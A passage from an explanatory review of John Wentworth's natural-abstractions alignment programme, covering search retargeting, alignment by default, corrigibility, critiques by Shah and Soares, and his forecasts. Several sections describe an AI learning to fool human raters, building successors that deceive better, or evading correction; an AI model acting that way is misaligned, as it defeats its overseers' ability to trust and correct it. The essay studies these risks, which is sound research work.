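Wentworth lists several complications. The AI probably won't have a ready-made concept of exactly the right target, so researchers would have to compose one in its internal language. They'd probably have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search process is still forming, because otherwise a misaligned AI might develop first. He also doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

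Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that advanced AIs will contain a search process that anyone can redirect. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to consider. Suppose Nora's AI has learned to suggest things that please her, and it generates ten reassuring messages to send her about Leo. If researchers redirect the final choice towards Leo's wellbeing, the AI will send whichever of the ten does him the most good, but it still won't consider suggesting a doctor.

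Wentworth answered that good methods for generating plans don't have to be tied to one goal. For example, a program looking for a way through a maze can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. The same method is useful for any destination in any maze. He expects general-purpose AIs to contain methods like this and knowledge of the environment that helps with many goals.

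He also pointed to people, who can evidently take on new goals and plan for them. One colleague's job, for example, had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah said he would not expect to be able to redirect an adult's search easily, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be very unlike a normal person.

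Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they were imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a system that is one big search for one fixed goal. Wentworth had pictured a search process that the AI calls repeatedly, as when it breaks "help Leo" into "find a doctor" and "book an appointment". Only the outermost call needs a new target. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he expected real systems to be more specialised.

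Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to make the case for specialisation. Stockfish searches possible moves, but it relies on rules for judging who is likely to win. If somebody redirected it to collect as many pawns as possible, those rules would be nearly useless. An AI redirected towards Leo's wellbeing might likewise be bad at promoting it, and lose out to AIs that nobody had redirected. Wentworth accepted that training pushes towards specialisation, but replied that specialised systems won't be the general AIs that pose most of the risk.

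The experiments don't settle this. The Sokoban network plans ahead, but nobody has shown that it keeps its goal separate from its planning. Wentworth suggests that if dangerous intelligence requires a redirectable search, a system without one might not be very dangerous. That condition is doubtful, because an AI with enough specialised skills in persuasion and hacking could do a great deal of harm without a general method of planning.

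### Leaving it to training

*Alignment By Default* describes how steps 3 to 5 might happen on their own. Developers first train a network to predict a huge amount of data, which may give it a simple representation of human values. They then train it further on feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a rough proxy for people's values, but the network can score well by using the representation it already has "as a proxy for our proxy", in Wentworth's phrase.

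This is his answer, as of 2020, to the objection that an AI may understand a value without being motivated by it. A network that only predicts people need not act on Nora's concern for Leo. Training on feedback might lead it to do so, because it already has the concept and can easily use it.

The trouble is that a smart network also has a concept of the people who give the feedback. Suppose raters judge whether Leo is well from recordings of his calls, and are wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are random, the network can't predict them, and "Leo is well" fits the ratings as well as any concept could. But if the mistakes happen because a cheerful voice always fools the raters, "the raters will think Leo is well" fits the ratings perfectly, while "Leo is well" still gets 5% of them wrong.

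If the concept of wellbeing mispredicts 5% of the ratings, recording where the errors are takes about 0.29 bits per rating. If the concept of what raters will think makes no errors but takes 1,000 bits more to specify, it gives the shorter overall description after about 3,500 ratings. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but each additional rating still favours the wrong concept.

Wentworth therefore needs feedback that is good enough to pick out human values but too poor for the network to work out how people produced it. He admits that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave a 70% chance that the network has a simple representation of human values and, if it does, a 10–20% chance that the rest of the approach works. This makes about 10% overall, and he put the chance that it would work in the long term at about half that. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood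 of Alignment by Default* suggests about 30%.

The long term looks worse because the first AI would have to help design its successors, and nobody could be sure at first whether it really cared about Leo or only about how things look to the raters. If it cares about Leo, it will try to build an AI that does too, but otherwise it will build one that is better at fooling the raters.

In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth still expected the natural abstractions part to work but thought the feedback would probably fail. He cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that human raters make regular and predictable errors, so the best explanation of their answers includes those errors. An AI that understands Leo's wellbeing perfectly may be better at predicting when Nora will be wrong about it. If this argument is right, steps 3 to 5 do need deliberate work.

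### Which concept should the AI pursue?

Wentworth originally wanted the AI to learn human values as a whole and act on them. By the end of 2022 he saw this as a long-term goal and had become interested in other targets for the first very capable AIs. One was *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't try to evade their control. A corrigible AI would tell Nora what it had noticed about Leo, and would stop if she or Leo asked.

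Wentworth had previously doubted that corrigibility was a single concept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to define it mathematically and found that it conflicted with maximising expected utility. He had also expected an AI with the right values to be corrigible anyway, to the extent that people want it to be.

An argument by Yudkowsky made Wentworth reconsider whether corrigibility is a natural concept. An AI that is about to build another AI, and knows it may make mistakes, has good reason to want the new AI to accept correction. Any mind that builds other minds is in this position, so many different minds might form the concept of corrigibility. One reader thought this argument was circular, because AIs would build corrigible successors only if they already had the concept. Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility *might* be a natural concept.

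He also began to treat the choice of target as an empirical question. Researchers would look at which concepts an AI can easily express in its internal language and choose a suitable one. When he proposed retargeting the search, he guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". His 2023 plan was to understand abstraction well enough for reliable interpretability, look through the AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search. The 2025 update keeps this outline.

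This plan uses interpretability to find a target, so interpretability doesn't replace value learning or corrigibility. The change makes steps 1 and 2 less demanding. The AI now needs only a reasonable concept of what Nora is asking for and a disposition to let her change her mind, rather than a concept that covers everything she values and how she would trade one thing off against another.

A modest target would also weaken several of the objections. If Nora is wrong about what makes her happy, or her idea of a good life for Leo changes over the years, a corrigible AI can adjust as she corrects it. But it depends on her thinking to correct it, and she could still fail to notice that Leo is unwell. "What Nora is asking for" also has close variants, such as what she said, what she meant and what she would approve of afterwards.

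### Is the concept the hard part?

Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AIs that would learn and plan somewhat as brains do, thinks the programme doesn't focus on the most important bottlenecks.

There could be other bottlenecks. Nobody can direct the AI at the concept of wellbeing until it has learned the concept, and by then it may already be pursuing something else. Once researchers have directed it there, it may think of plans unlike anything in its training, and its concept may not apply sensibly to their results. The AI's intentions may also be harder to identify than its concepts. Researchers can find the concept of a friend in trouble by showing the AI a thousand examples and seeing what becomes active, but they have no comparable set of examples for "I intend to deceive Nora".

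Wentworth argues in defence that abstraction is a *robust* bottleneck, meaning that it blocks many different plans. Researchers who want to find an intention inside an AI first need to know how the AI represents anything. To get the AI to pursue Leo's wellbeing in unfamiliar circumstances, they need to know what makes two situations count as the same kind of thing.

This is a good reason to study abstraction, but it doesn't completely answer Byrnes. A problem can block many plans without being the hardest part of any of them. If researchers could reliably find an AI's concept of wellbeing, they would still need to make the AI act on it and keep acting on it as it learned. The theory of natural abstractions is little help with either.

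## The dispute over progress, method and time

If abstraction is a bottleneck for alignment, whether to work on it depends on how many alignment plans it blocks and how quickly researchers are making progress on it. Wentworth has reported on his progress at the end of nearly every year since 2021, usually with forecasts, so outsiders can check part of his record.

### The case for starting with abstraction

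Wentworth makes his fullest case in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He argues that a problem that blocks many known plans will probably also block plans nobody has thought of yet. He compares the situation to that of an engineer in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier but doesn't know which design will work. Quick prototyping and a way to see the electric fields inside a device would help with almost any design.

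He thinks a theory of abstraction would be useful in the same way. Suppose researchers want to search a physics simulation for anything that copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy is perfect down to the atom, so most of the work is defining when one thing counts as a copy of another. He also guesses that 60–80% of philosophy is finding precise definitions for concepts people already use.

These estimates are impressions, and they include almost any problem of definition as a problem of abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in *Natural Abstractions* that concepts such as "agency" and "optimiser" look more like mathematical abstractions than physical ones like "tree", so a theory built for physical concepts might not cover them. In 2023, Wentworth said the biggest piece still missing from natural latents was an extension to pure mathematics.

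Wentworth also defends putting theory before engineering. He argues that someone in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower would have done better to test materials and learn how beams break than to build taller and taller towers. He adds that trial and error fixes only the problems people notice, and he expects the worst dangers from AI to go unnoticed.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, argues that if abstraction is natural, researchers can learn about it from ordinary physical systems without waiting for a powerful AI. One test case he and Lorell use is a rigid object moving through a simulation. The simulation can represent the object as a set of connected particles, or as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. Only the particles move with the object, but a good definition should identify the same object in both representations. Wentworth and Lorell have also tried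 ideas on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

Such tests take days to code and can expose a bad definition early. But they only test claims about the world, so a definition could pass all of them and still not describe what any mind learns.

### Two reviews in 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought abstraction was an important direction and were glad that somebody was working on it. Their main worry about the progress so far was the lack of experiments. Wentworth had originally developed the theory to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. In April, September and December of 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but by early 2023 there had been no major ones. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers were making progress on universality without the theory.

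The three reviewers also objected that the informal proofs make it easy to confuse a conjecture with a result, and that the programme engaged too little with existing research. One neighbouring field, partial information decomposition, divides what two variables reveal about a third into what both reveal, what only one reveals, and what they reveal only in combination. Researchers in that field have proved that no measure of the shared part can satisfy all the conditions they would like. Wentworth told the reviewers that he didn't find this work useful because it deals with small systems, where he doubted that redundancy has a good definition. Natural latents do apply to as few as two variables, though many pairs don't have one.

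Wentworth accepted several criticisms but defended his way of working. He replied that academia rewards work that is hard to attack, while he was trying to find the right answers quickly. He had run some simple checks on small image networks the previous summer, and he ran experiments only to learn things he needed to know. He also warned that experimenters in a poorly understood field often don't measure what they think they are measuring. One reviewer agreed that academics over-polish their work, but thought that more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster.

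The record of the proofs since then mostly supports the reviewer. The reviewers turned two of Wentworth's sketches into full proofs, but three of his other proofs failed, including the one he and Lorell announced in August 2025. That theorem was still true, so Wentworth's intuitions may be better than his proofs, but anyone building on a result needs to know which proofs hold.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a harsher review in 2023. He shared Wentworth's hopes for the programme and had questioned him at length, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. In his experience, Wentworth would make an exciting claim in English and cite a theorem to support it, but the theorem would turn out to be merely suggestive. One theorem required infinitely many variables, and Soares asked how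 it could apply to windows, of which there are only finitely many.

Soares saw this as a matter of trust, because researchers rely on each other to know exactly what their own results establish. He wondered whether Wentworth had only meant that the mathematics encouraged him in beliefs he held for other reasons. Wentworth read a draft and rejected that interpretation. He did concede that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists, which is much of what needs explaining. On balance, Soares still favoured the research direction, though he was less enthusiastic than Wentworth.

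Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents answers the complaint about infinity well, because its theorems cover finite systems and state how much error they allow. It also partly answers the complaint about informality, since it gives exact conditions and short proofs that others can check.

Most of the other criticisms still stand. The paper takes the choice of observables as given and ignores the computation needed to find a translation. It doesn't divide shared information into separate concepts or show that training produces natural latents. Soares had wanted to know why the world so often allows short summaries. The paper states what must be true for an exact natural latent to exist, but except in particular cases such as a gas, it doesn't explain why the world would meet that condition, even roughly. It also doesn't fill the gap in experiments, and most recent evidence about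 whether networks share concepts comes from researchers outside the programme.

### Forecasts and results

According to *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth had given his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. He had privately estimated that it would take about eight years from the end of 2021, with three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. A year later he thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower, which he noted can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality.

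| What Wentworth hoped for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments, by mid-2022 | He didn't produce them, and an attempt on the Game of Life failed |
| A paper based on his 2022 proof about the form natural abstractions take | He found that the proof was wrong |
| A 40% chance, as of 2022, that alignment researchers would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of networks | By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach |
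| A simple product based on an image generator, as of 2023 | Three to four months of work didn't succeed |
| A much better fluid simulator, as a possible product in 2024 | Several weeks of work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year |

The product was an image editor meant to let users change a picture by changing natural latents inside the network that generated it, for example to move one person's head. To save time, Wentworth and Lorell tried the easiest version of every step. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

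This failure is weak evidence against the theory, because a hasty attempt could fail even if the theory were right, but it does bear on the method. Wentworth had argued in 2021 that experiments on selection theorems are most useful when they fail, but a failure is useful only if the experiment is designed to show what went wrong.

The results with the editor also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022 Wentworth reported that calculating "local" natural abstractions in an image network worked quite well. He later explained that this was a small network for handwritten digits, and that the results with the editor were about as good, but he had raised his standards. In the first experiment he was content if a change moved anything in a natural way.

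At the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50%. He and Lorell had estimated that year that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel that they were roughly on track. He thought this was possible, since he credited working with Lorell with a threefold gain already. The results so far were, he said, far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. (Some of his time had also gone into training other researchers. He believes his course saves each of them at least three years, though that is his own assessment.)

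The core theory was originally due around the end of 2024. A year later, Wentworth described natural latents as arguably the first core piece of a future theory, and said that he and Lorell were looking for the next one. They want to know how natural abstractions are best represented, how high-level laws such as the gas laws follow from low-level behaviour, and how to fill in realistic detail from a high-level description. The theory has made progress since 2021, but the three-year estimate was too optimistic.

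### Has theory run ahead of observation?

A commenter on the 2025 update compared Wentworth to the scholars Francis Bacon criticised, who leapt from a few observations to the most general principles instead of working up to them gradually. The commenter's example is that natural latents apply to both particular objects and kinds of object. One latent might be over patches of a single gear, and another over many different gears. The commenter thinks this lumps together things that linguists learned to separate long ago, and would rather start by studying particular words in detail.

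Another commenter agreed, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. A strong economy depends on a great many ideas, and a mind's ability to form concepts probably does too. This commenter found natural latents an interesting contribution, but thought thousands of people had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought that went too far.

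A good theory often unites things that look different, so using one definition for objects and kinds isn't a mistake in itself. The shared definition would be more convincing if the theory predicted something new about either. So far, the theory's examples have mostly reproduced known answers, such as the temperature of a gas.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth replies to people who think the world is too messy for such a theory. He once argued to a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved organisms in any depth. A textbook by the biologist Uri Alon changed his mind by showing that the networks that regulate genes are full of structure people can understand. He now thinks systems look hopelessly complex when researchers describe them in the wrong units. This is a good reason to expect that simple structure exists. But biologists found the structure Alon describes by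 examining real gene networks, which is closer to the method the commenter recommends.

The 2025 update includes a plan that starts from observation. Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world and look for patterns that recur in what the networks represent. Wentworth prefers images to text because words are already high-level human descriptions, which makes it harder to work back from them to physical things. He also worries that findings about today's networks won't apply to later ones, which is one reason he doesn't want to rely on those findings alone.

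### Is there enough time?

In 2023 Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy only if powerful AI were about 18 to 24 months away. He expected to need less than a year to put together the best available method, and wanted a margin for delays. He thought that until then, even partial progress on understanding would be worth more than anything else he could do.

At the end of 2024, John Wentworth's best guess was that people were overexcited about the new reasoning models, that AI able to improve itself broadly was about ten years away, and that a slump in the field was likely within a year or so. He also thought it possible that such AI was only two to three years away. No slump had come by October 2026. If the shorter timeline is right, he would have reached his own threshold for changing strategy between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. In his 2025 update he gives no new estimate,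 but says that he and Lorell mostly plan to keep working on foundations until very late.

Wentworth expects that if time is short, people will have to hand some of the research to AI, and that human understanding will then be the main limit. He has illustrated this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't understand what he is asking for. Similarly, researchers who don't understand alignment could ask an AI for the wrong thing, or fail to distinguish real progress from plausible nonsense.

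AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

The programme has already benefited from this kind of help. Lorell got his 2026 proof about stochastic and deterministic natural latents from language models, 16 months after he and Wentworth had offered a bounty for one. Lean would also have rejected the faulty step in their 2025 attempt. Human understanding now limits work on proofs less than it did, because a researcher can trust a checked proof without following every line. Wentworth's defence of informal proofs is also weaker. He hadn't wanted to spend time formalising definitions he expected to replace, but this takes much less of his time if an AI can do it.

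Formal proof can't settle which definitions to use. Lean can verify that a mediator determines anything redundant, but not that a natural latent is what people mean by "dog", or that large random groups of dogs are the right observables. Theorems have been proved about natural latents, condensation and the versions based on shortest programs, but more theorems wouldn't show which one describes what minds learn.

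AI could still help with definitions indirectly. Researchers often reject a definition after finding a case that satisfies it but clearly shouldn't, such as the code in which any 2% of the pieces reveal a secret. An AI that found such cases within hours would help them discard bad definitions sooner. It could also run the experiments on trained networks that researchers in the programme have mostly put off. Someone would still have to recognise that a case is a counterexample, which requires knowing what the definition was supposed to capture.
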